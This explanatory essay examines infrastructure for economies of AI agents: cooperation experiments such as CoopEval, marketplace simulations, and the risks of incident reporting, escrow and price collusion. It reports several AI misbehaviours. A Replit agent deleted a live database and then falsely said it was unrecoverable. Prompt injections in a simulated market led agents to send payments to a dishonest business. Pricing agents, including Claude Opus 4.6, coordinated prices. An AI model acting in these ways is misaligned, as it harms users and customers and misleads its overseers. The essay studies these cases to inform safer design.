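The volunteer-run AI Incident Database collects cases of other kinds of harm, mostly from the press. Since January 2026, a California law has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and it also provides for reports from the public. But the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe, so the shop's $2,000 loss would not qualify. Chan and colleagues wanted reports from agents, but no common standard for such reports appears to be in use.

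There is also no common standard for undoing an agent's actions. Forrester's *MCP Doesn’t Stand For “Many Critical Problems”*, an undated opinion piece, criticizes MCP for lacking a rollback mechanism, a central audit trail and a standard way to revoke access.

Rollback works where one company controls the records. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it. The customer recovered the data with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. Card networks can also reverse a payment, because the banks on both sides have accepted the networks' rules. The shop and the data collector have no such agreement. The collector could restore its own database to the hour before the mistake, but the shop would still have to get 40 parcels back.

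## What experiments show about institutions for language-model agents

Laboratory experiments can test whether an institution makes agents more honest by comparing how the same agents deal with each other with and without it. Payment records and incident reports don't allow this comparison, because nobody has recorded the same agents under both conditions. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the same games under several institutions, and believe they were the first to do so.

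The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning), and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each model to maximize its own points.

Four of the five games are social dilemmas, in which each player is tempted to defect although everyone would do better if all cooperated:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0.
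- In the public goods game, each of three players can give up 1 point to create 1.5 points, which all three share equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money to a partner, who can share the proceeds or keep them. This is the closest of the five to the $7 report trade.

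The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check and doesn't count towards the overall scores. Each player can join a hunt that gives a large reward only if both take part, or choose a smaller, safe reward. Neither player gains by staying out if the other joins.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Repetition means that the same players meet again. In CoopEval, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw what had happened in the last three rounds. As in the weekly report trade, the prospect of later rounds can make cooperation the better choice. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma will defect forever after a single defection, cooperating earns a player 10 points in total on average, while defecting earns 7.

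With reputation, partners change every round, and each player sees how the new partner has recently behaved. A richer version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others, and so on.

Mediation adds a third party that plays for anyone who delegates to it. For example, a mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by refusing.

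Under contracting, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose each player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2 points and the defector gets 3 − 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

For mediation and contracting, each model proposed a mediator or contract. The models then voted, and each could use or reject the winning proposal.

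In theory, all four institutions can sustain cooperation. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each institution has an equilibrium that yields that outcome's payoffs. In the proof, players follow the cooperative plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from it. For repetition and reputation, this works only if further rounds are likely enough. The result is weaker for the simpler form of reputation and for the three-round histories in the experiment, because players may not want to carry out the punishments they have threatened.

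The theorem doesn't say which equilibrium players will reach. Universal defection, with everyone rejecting every contract, is still an equilibrium too.

### Contracting did best, but not in every game

Tewolde and colleagues rescaled payoffs so that 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The columns for single games show the average payoffs they published, rescaled here in the same way.

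| Institution | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
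| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without an institution, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most games. This is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't make agents cooperate when their instructions and the rules of the game reward defection.

The overall ranking does not show how much results differed between games. Nearly all of contracting's lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did better than either contracting or mediation, and even the simpler form of reputation recovered two thirds of the possible gain. In the stag hunt, contracting helped least. Players averaged 4.33 points out of 5 with contracting, 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation and 3.67 with no institution. The researchers suspect that contracts were too complicated for the weaker models.

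Contracting also divided the gains unequally. On the overall scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Under repetition, the six models' averages ranged only from 0.50 to 0.65. Contract payments can move points between players, so a model that accepts poor terms can lose even when its partners cooperate.

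Weaker models sometimes did better than stronger ones. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have kept if everyone had defected. Claude's result varied widely between runs, so it may not reflect how the model generally performs, but it shows that being able to refuse a contract doesn't protect an agent that fails to notice a bad one.

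### What happens when successful models spread

In a real market, users would probably switch to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that began with equal shares of the six models. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current population gained share from those that earned less.

With no institution, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated, which lowered its score, so it died out and the average score fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With institutions, the average rose to 0.992 for repetition, 0.999 for contracting and 1.000 for mediation, as models that cooperated poorly became less common and those that remained cooperated with one another. The repetition result is the most encouraging because it needs no third party or enforceable agreement. The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation because its payoffs don't separate into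 fixed pairings of models.

This is selection among six existing models, none of which learned anything new. No agent was built to exploit the others, for instance by writing contracts that look fair but favour itself. Users also choose agents for reasons other than earnings, such as price.

### Why more history did not help

The low scores for reputation in CoopEval are a bad sign for ERC-8004 and other public rating systems, especially since CoopEval's records were accurate. One cause was that models often defected at the start. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected in at least half of its first rounds under reputation. Players who saw that a partner had just defected then defected against it 80% to 100% of the time. Cooperating also brought little benefit, because models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than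 with one that had no record.

The richer records did not help as expected, although they could have prevented some misjudgments. If a seller refuses to deal with a known cheat, someone who sees only the refusal might think the seller is the cheat, but the buyer's history would explain it. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra history became clutter, while a contract states openly how it changes the payoffs. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on how to interpret a record, such as whether punishing a cheat should count against the punisher.

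However, the evidence that extra history does harm is weak. About two thirds of the gap between the two forms of reputation comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also tried five combinations of history length and continuation chance in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the richer form did better in two of them. The evidence is much clearer that both forms did worse than the other institutions in the four social dilemmas.

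A marketplace could show agents a single score or a label such as "in good standing" instead of raw histories. That would be easier to use, but CoopEval didn't test it.

### Do the deployed standards supply contracts or mediators?

Contracting and mediation had the highest overall scores, but A2A, MCP and the payment standards provide little of either. In CoopEval, the software always knew what each player had done and moved the points automatically, whereas x402's escrow option depends on someone's judgement of the report. The Prisoner's Dilemma contract above would stop rewarding cooperation if a judge misread at least a quarter of all actions.

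A mediator for the report trade could collect the $7 and the report and exchange them only once it had both, whereas x402's escrow holds only the money. Kang and Diponegoro find nothing about governance in A2A's four official example extensions.

The standards also lack CoopEval's procedure for choosing terms. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, so the group often needed only one good proposal. Under x402's escrow option, only the seller can propose who decides what happens to the money. Tewolde warns that CoopEval compares particular versions of each institution, and that contracting and mediation may succeed because of the proposal and voting stage. A deployed contract system without that stage could do considerably worse than 0.801.

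### A simulated market of shops and customers

CoopEval assigns players their partners and tells them the exact payoffs. In a real market, agents also have to search, compare offers and recognize false advertising. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market, to study these tasks. Each customer had an agent that looked for a restaurant or contractor, and each business had an agent that answered questions and made offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

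A customer might want a particular dish and live music. The order is worth twice the dish's average price if the restaurant meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12 at a restaurant with live music and loses $10 at one without.

When the software gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, but they did less well when they had to search for themselves. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do.

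The researchers then let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, hidden commands like those in context poisoning of Agent Cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send all payments to the dishonest business.

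All the models tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. The lowest rate, 60%, was for GPT-4.1 looking for contractors, which chose the third offer 13.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions.

These figures show which offers agents accepted but don't measure how much money they lost by not waiting. The loss could be large. If three sellers offer the report, worth $10 to the buyer, at $9, $7 and $5 in that order, a buyer that takes the first offer gains $1 instead of $5. Sellers would then have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices, and an honest newcomer with a slow server would rarely make a sale.

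A market rule could correct this without changing the models. The marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and show them together in random order. The contract net protocol already had a deadline for bids in 1980, but A2A's core has none.

Magentic Marketplace provides little evidence about commitment, because no business in it takes payment and then fails to deliver. Its agents can search, exchange messages, make offers and pay, but they can't leave reviews or request refunds. They also don't learn from earlier purchases.

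### Bargaining in A2A-style messages

None of these experiments ran over A2A, MCP or AP2. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) came closest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*. They wrote message formats for bargaining and auctions that could be sent inside A2A tasks, and a checker that blocks rule-breaking messages. Their published sample code passes messages directly between the two models, without an A2A server, so it doesn't test the formats over A2A.

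In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent values A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Splitting both goods evenly produces 300 points in total, while giving each agent all of its preferred good produces 400. The researchers ran 30 trials per condition with each of two Llama models, which are much weaker than the leading models of 2026.

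When the agents only talked, their agreements captured about 75% of the possible value, no more than an even split would have. The bargaining format raised this to 84% for the larger model but only 76% for the smaller one. Adding the checker made the smaller model's results much more consistent. Albayaydh and Zhao report the same effect for the larger model, but its standard deviation fell only from 0.066 to 0.058, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

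Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the one that valued it at 90 won every time. With the larger model, the winner always bid exactly 90. With the smaller model, the winner bid 90 in only 1 of 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. They treat this as a sign that the auction's guarantee of honest bidding depends on the model.

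That overstates the problem somewhat. Any bid above 65 would have won at the same price, so the inaccurate bids made no difference to the outcome here. But if a competitor had bid 80, an agent that bid 75 would have missed a gain of 10. The guarantee is only that honest bidding is at least as good as any alternative, and a weak model may fail to work that out.

A third task suggests that group decisions are harder. Three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. The researchers blame flaws in their setup as well as the task's difficulty, so this is weak evidence about what better agents could do.

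### Tilli's objection to toy games

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli, who works at the foundation, argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about advanced agents in the real world. She gives four reasons. Results from simple games don't generalize well, and results from complex ones are hard to interpret. Models react to a game's wording, and the classic games are probably in their training data. Models may cooperate only because they are bad at pursuing their goals, which would make the results falsely reassuring. They may also behave differently when they recognize a test. The foundation also helped to fund CoopEval.

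CoopEval weakens the third reason. The newer models it tested defected consistently when defection benefited them and cooperated far more when the rules changed, which looks more like strategy than incompetence. Their written reasoning also referred mostly to their own gain. This is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and the judge that classified them, GPT-5.2, was also one of the players.

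The other three reasons still apply. The researchers removed the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are easy to recognize, and they suspect that familiarity helped the models do best in that game. The prompt also told each model it was playing a game for points. An agent that defects in that setting might never keep a real customer's $7, and one that cooperates in the test might cheat if a company had trained it to maximize profit.

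Tilli would rather study the properties that lead agents to cooperate, such as whether an agent keeps promises even to its own disadvantage, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it punishes those who break norms. Researchers would measure how strongly each agent shows a property and, separately, how that property affects the outcome when agents interact. Simulated games would still be useful for testing predictions based on these measurements. She acknowledges that the method could work less well if researchers define a property badly or overlook an important one.

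This approach could help explain CoopEval's results for reputation. One test could check whether a model can tell from a seller's record that the seller is likely to cheat, and another whether the model then refuses to buy. Clearer records might help models that fail the first test, but better records alone would not be enough for models that pass it and buy anyway.

Tilli's proposal doesn't cover institutions, but she agrees that agents will need them. Tewolde argues for studying institutions because a platform's designer may have little influence over the agents that use it. For example, knowing an agent's properties would be of limited use to a marketplace that can't control which agents turn up.

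### When cooperation is collusion

CoopEval's scores count only the players' gains. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the players are competing sellers, and the "cooperative" outcome is for both to charge the highest price, $5. Without an institution, the sellers undercut each other and earned about $2.20 each on average. Contracting raised this to about $4.10, and to the full $5 after the simulated selection. Charging $5 together would amount to price-fixing against the sellers' customers, who aren't players in the game.

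Tewolde and colleagues warn that collusion can reduce overall welfare and advise caution in using their results. Tewolde describes continuing work on whether institutions can support useful cooperation without also helping agents collude or exploit weaker ones. The tested version of contracting does not distinguish a promise to deliver a report from a promise not to undercut a competitor. In both cases, the players agree on a payment and the software enforces it.

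## Whether the market will supply what is missing

A2A and x402 are both less than two years old, and the first online shops also lacked reliable ratings and payment protection. Companies may add much of what is missing from the agent standards once customers ask for it. They are likely to add a safeguard if whoever pays for it also benefits, and much less likely if the benefits go to someone else.

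### What companies can sell

In the $7 report trade, the buyer and seller together gain $6 if the sale goes ahead and nothing if the buyer is too cautious to pay. If an escrow service charged each side 25 cents, each would still gain $2.75. A company that could run the service for less than 50 cents a sale would make a profit, and no government would have to require it.

Online commerce offers a precedent. Alibaba built the payment service Alipay in the early 2000s because Chinese shoppers were reluctant to pay strangers on its marketplace, Taobao. Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. Chan and colleagues see a similar incentive to build commitment devices for agents. They point out that private companies already sell escrow and that Kickstarter runs a business based on assurance contracts.

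Customers also give marketplaces a reason to check identity. Ride-hailing and delivery companies such as Uber and DoorDash verify their workers' identities, partly because passengers worry about safety. A marketplace for agents would have the same reason to check who is behind each agent, and would also want to keep out people who run many false accounts. Oversight tools make an agent more useful to its own user, for example by letting a person help a stuck agent instead of restarting the job. They work even if no other company adopts them, whereas an agent ID is useless until others recognize it.

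On this view, the market should supply identity checks, escrow and oversight, starting with large marketplaces and expensive purchases. Chan and colleagues expect high demand for certificates in government and in regulated fields such as health, where software often already has to meet quality standards. Visa's vetting of agent operators and the escrow option for x402 fit the prediction because private parties built both.

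An escrow fee would make the smallest purchases uneconomical. Online commerce has also relied on more than the market. American shoppers could trust unknown websites partly because they already had a legal right to dispute card charges.

### What benefits someone else

Suppose a cheated buyer needs $1 worth of time to document a fraud, and the report would save 100 later buyers an average of 10 cents each. The report would be worth $10 to them, but the buyer who writes it gets nothing. Economists call such a report a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Markets usually supply too few public goods.

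Companies have another reason not to report incidents. Reports can help a company improve its product, but Chan and colleagues note that they can also give it a reputation for unsafe agents. They suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation. NASA has run such a system in the United States since 1976, and pilots who promptly report a mistake can avoid some penalties. A similar system would help AI companies learn from one another's failures, but it would not help the shop that received 40 false orders find out whom to pursue. Chan and colleagues think accountability will probably require governments to intervene.

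They also want agents to report on other agents. Such reports would be most valuable for agents that people run on their own computers, where no company can watch them. But capable agents could flood a reporting system with convincing false reports, and someone would have to pay to sort through them.

Redress has a similar problem. The data collector has no reason to voluntarily accept a rule that would make it compensate the shop. Merchants may also resist rollbacks, because they can't plan their stock without knowing how many orders customers will reverse. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance to pay for rollbacks without making people careless. If an insurer covered the shop's $2,000 loss but made the collector pay the first $200, the collector would still have a reason to watch its agent.

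Even oversight, which users want, can reduce a company's income. Chan and colleagues compare it with social media, where better controls over sensational posts would improve the service for users but could reduce advertising revenue. An AI company that earns money from purchases or advertisements might also hesitate to let users limit how their agents shop or which advertisements the agents view. A business that depends on advertising could also favour a communication protocol that makes it hard for agents to block advertisements from other agents. These are predictions, but the motive already exists, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

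Comparing who pays with who benefits gives a rough forecast for each of the ten functions:

| Function | Who mostly pays | Who mostly benefits | Likely result without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and bargaining | Developers | Both trading partners | Common message formats, few shared bargaining rules |
| Identity | The agent's owner | Trading partners and injured outsiders | Checks on large marketplaces, gaps elsewhere |
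| Credible claims | Sellers | Buyers and honest sellers | Certificates in regulated fields, unchecked claims elsewhere |
| Commitment | Both trading partners, through fees | Both trading partners | Escrow for purchases large enough to cover the fee |
| Reputation and sanctions | Reviewers and marketplaces | Later buyers and honest sellers | Ratings that stay on one marketplace |
| Collective choice | Whoever organizes the group | Every member | Rules that marketplaces write themselves |
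| Oversight | Developers and users | Users and outsiders | Approval and stop controls, except where they cost the developer revenue |
| Incident reporting | Victims and companies that report | Future victims | Little beyond reports of security flaws |
| Redress | Sellers and payment companies | Buyers and injured outsiders | Refunds for some customers, little for outsiders |
| Limits on abuse | Colluding sellers and dominant platforms | Customers and newcomers | Very little |

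A marketplace has mixed motives about price-fixing. If it takes 5% of each sale, it earns 35 cents on a $7 report and 45 cents on a $9 one. It would benefit from acting against price-fixing only if high prices drove away enough buyers.

### The pull of a common standard

Network effects complicate the forecast because a protocol becomes more useful to each company as others adopt it, so a popular protocol can beat a better one. Chan and colleagues expect smaller developers, even those with better features, to struggle against developers with large existing networks. Once most companies have adopted a protocol, leaving it means losing traffic, and a safer alternative may bring benefits only after enough others have switched.

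Dominant companies can also gain by keeping their systems incompatible. A restaurant can't transfer its profile from Yelp to Google, and a developer could similarly promote its own agents by making its reputation system hard to use with other developers' agents. In the report trade, an established seller that moved to a new marketplace might have to give away its first report to build a record there, at an effective cost of $7. If the new marketplace charged 30 cents less per sale, the seller would need 24 sales to recover that cost. The old marketplace can therefore charge more without losing its sellers. The EU's Digital Markets Act has made some digital platforms more compatible, but Chan and colleagues are unsure whether similar rules could work for agents.

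Some incentives for agents to use separate infrastructure may be temporary. In early 2025, agents had trouble with websites built for people, so a separate channel with simpler pages would have attracted them and let websites apply special rules to them. Chan and colleagues warned that agents could soon learn to manage without such a channel. By the end of that year, some agents already presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers.

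### The case for public authority

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) argues that markets work well only when many legal rules support them. Gillian Hadfield also co-wrote the 2025 infrastructure paper with Chan, so the two works are not independent.

Hadfield and Koh's main example is identity, which is partly a legal creation. Rulers in Qin China imposed surnames in the fourth century BC to collect taxes and conscript soldiers. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. Today a company must register with an American state before it can sue in that state's courts. Even private services such as credit ratings depend on legal identity, because a rating is useless if nobody knows which person or company it describes. Agents have no such register. If Hadfield and Koh are right, companies can build escrow and ratings on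 top of legal identity but can't create it themselves.

Governments could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered owner who is liable for whatever it does. Suppose the data collector's agent causes a $2,000 loss in one job out of 10,000, or 20 cents per job on average. If the collector has to pay for these losses, it will buy a monitoring program that halves the risk for 5 cents per job, because the program saves it 10 cents per job. If the collector never has to pay for them, the program is only an expense. But, as Hadfield and Koh explain, the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could not foresee or avoid. An owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it will do.

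Alternatively, the law could treat agents like corporations, which own property and appear in court under their own names. An agent would then need assets that a court could seize. An agent with $50 in its account could not repay a $2,000 loss, so the law would probably have to require a minimum deposit or insurance, as many countries require insurance for cars.

Hadfield and Koh also consider licences for agents that work in areas such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, but leave open whether public or private bodies should issue them. They do not assume that more record-keeping is always better. A permanent record could exclude an agent that broke one contract by accident, and some theoretical work they cite finds that erasing records can help cooperation last.

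Hadfield and Koh acknowledge that there is some historical support for relying on private institutions. In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of medieval trade at the Champagne fairs. In the model, a merchant paid a private judge before a deal to check whether the other party had ignored an earlier ruling. A merchant who had made this check could complain if the other party cheated, and anyone who refused to pay damages lost future trade. A similar service could protect the buyer of the $7 report without police or prisons. But Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the real fairs depended heavily on the counts of Champagne, whose officials enforced contracts.

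*The Agent Economy* (2026) takes the private approach much further. It proposes agents whose identities are independent of any human operator. They would hold their own digital wallets and build records on a blockchain so that they could trust each other without central intermediaries. This might suit two agents that both accept the blockchain's rules, but the shop with 40 false orders never agreed to them. The shop would have no owner to sue, and perhaps no way to seize the agent's money.

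In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry about failures that spread through a whole economy. All seven authors work at Google DeepMind, and one, Joel Leibo, also co-wrote the 2020 agenda. They use "permeability" to mean how easily events in agents' markets affect the human economy, and vice versa. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning, when automated trading helped to wipe about $1 trillion off American share prices within minutes.

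Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without a deliberate effort, a large and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. They describe this as a collective action problem because permeability depends on everyone's choices. A cautious company that kept its agents in a closed market would lose customers to competitors, and the wider economy would be hardly any safer.

Their proposals include open standards, trials supervised by regulators, and several tiers of oversight. AI overseers would watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, automated systems could freeze the flagged transactions and collect evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might even ban trade with unregistered agents.

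Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the law treat agents that act together as a single accountable entity, much like a company. The shop could then recover its $2,000 from the buyer, the seller and the data collector as a group, without proving whose agent made the mistake. But the buyer wanted a $7 report and may not know that the collector exists. If every small purchase carried the risk of a $2,000 bill, buyers might stop using agents. The rule would therefore need to divide the loss, perhaps by how much control each party had.

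### When better cooperation raises prices

Supplying everything on the checklist could also make some people worse off, as the 2020 agenda warned. Sellers' agents that cooperate well with one another might overcharge buyers, and researchers now have some evidence about how easily this happens.

Pricing software may already have had this effect in real markets. Hadfield and Koh cite Stephanie Assad and colleagues' study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted such software from 2017. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training, and competitors could sometimes exploit them. Language models avoid these problems. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models kept prices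 above the competitive level without being told to collude.

Agents that can talk to each other may not need to learn collusion gradually. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), simulated sellers of identical goods could exchange messages, and their instructions mentioned neither collusion nor cooperation. In one experiment, the price rose step by step as one seller tried a higher price and the others followed. In another, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar result from Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". The agents in these simulations faced no risk of fines or of complaints from real customers.

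*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives reasons for less alarm. Three agents that placed a high value on future profits raised prices 36% above the competitive level, but four raised them 11% and five only 3%. Collusion was also weaker between different kinds of agents, with prices rising by 10% when one agent valued future profits and the other valued only immediate ones.

This makes it important to keep markets open to new sellers. Identity checks and entry fees deter cheats, but if they also keep out a fourth and fifth honest seller, the higher prices could cost buyers more than fraud would. Hadfield and Koh also warn that a company selling agents to many competing firms could profit by supplying ones that are good at keeping prices high.

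High prices alone don't show that agents have formed a cartel, because a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the rest. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to change its price for one period, and compared its rival's prices in the two markets. Even a seller that only maximizes its current profit would follow 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut, so Tran and Yu counted a reaction as punishment only if it was stronger than that and undercutting was unprofitable.

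Of nine language models that set prices without extra training, only GPT-5.2 punished its rival for cutting prices. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, though only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. When other models reached such prices, they mostly did so through crude rules that ignored the market. For example, when the researchers multiplied all prices by ten, some models moved closer to the competitive price or further from it, although a change of currency unit should make no difference.

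Training can teach agents to punish price cuts. Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. When it then faced a copy of itself, it enforced high prices in four of nine training runs, though only against large cuts. A company that trains an agent purely for profit might therefore accidentally teach it to collude, but results from such a small model are weak evidence about what larger ones would learn.

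The results make commitment devices look riskier. If most agents don't punish undercutting, a contract could do it for them. Suppose two sellers split 100 buyers a week equally and both charge $9 for a report that costs $4 to make, so each earns $250. A seller that cut its price to $8.90 would win all 100 buyers and earn $490. But suppose each seller has also put a $300 deposit into a smart contract, and forfeits it to the other by listing a price below $9. Undercutting would then leave a seller $60 worse off that week. Someone would have to supply the contract with the listed prices, but that is much easier than judging whether a report is any good. Escrow technology may therefore work better for fixing prices than for guaranteeing an honest sale.

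Leaving escrow out of the standards would do little to stop collusion, and it would leave the buyer's $7 unprotected. Developers can already write contracts between colluding sellers on a public blockchain, and the simulated sellers raised prices using only messages, which A2A can carry. Escrow services could hold payments between buyers and sellers but refuse contracts among competitors. Price-fixing agreements are illegal in most countries, and a contract on a public ledger would be good evidence of one. However, Tran and Yu point out that competition law may not reach agents that keep prices high without any agreement.

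### Public projects and research proposals

Governments and researchers have begun to work on several of these gaps, but none of the efforts described here appears to have produced a system that deployed agents rely on.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026, sets research priorities, not policy. For agents in the economy, the priorities include ways to identify and authenticate agents, real-time monitoring, and adversarial tests of several agents working together. The Consensus also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. This supports the argument that customer demand alone will leave gaps, although the conclusion covers AI safety in general and not only trade between agents.

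In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports voluntary industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. That month it also asked for comments on a plan to show how organisations could identify their agents and control what they may access. This work could eventually help the shop find out whose agent placed an order, but companies would be free to ignore the standards.

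Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has set aside £50 million for Scaling Trust, a programme to help agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims on people's behalf. It funds research, open-source tools and an arena for testing them. Public money suits these tools because a company that built them for everyone might not recover the cost. They would still need to be widely adopted, since a free identity system is of little use if the large marketplaces keep their own.

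Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", based on the model cards in which AI companies describe their models. A card would list what a cooperation mechanism needs to work, what theory guarantees about it, which version researchers tested, how well it performed and what safety failures they saw. For an escrow service, the card could show how often the arbiter rejects good reports and how often it accepts worthless ones, which together determine whether cheating is profitable. It could also report whether sellers had used the service to fix prices. Mechanism cards are only an idea so far, and a service with poor results would have little reason to publish one, so a marketplace, an insurer or a regulator would probably have to require it.
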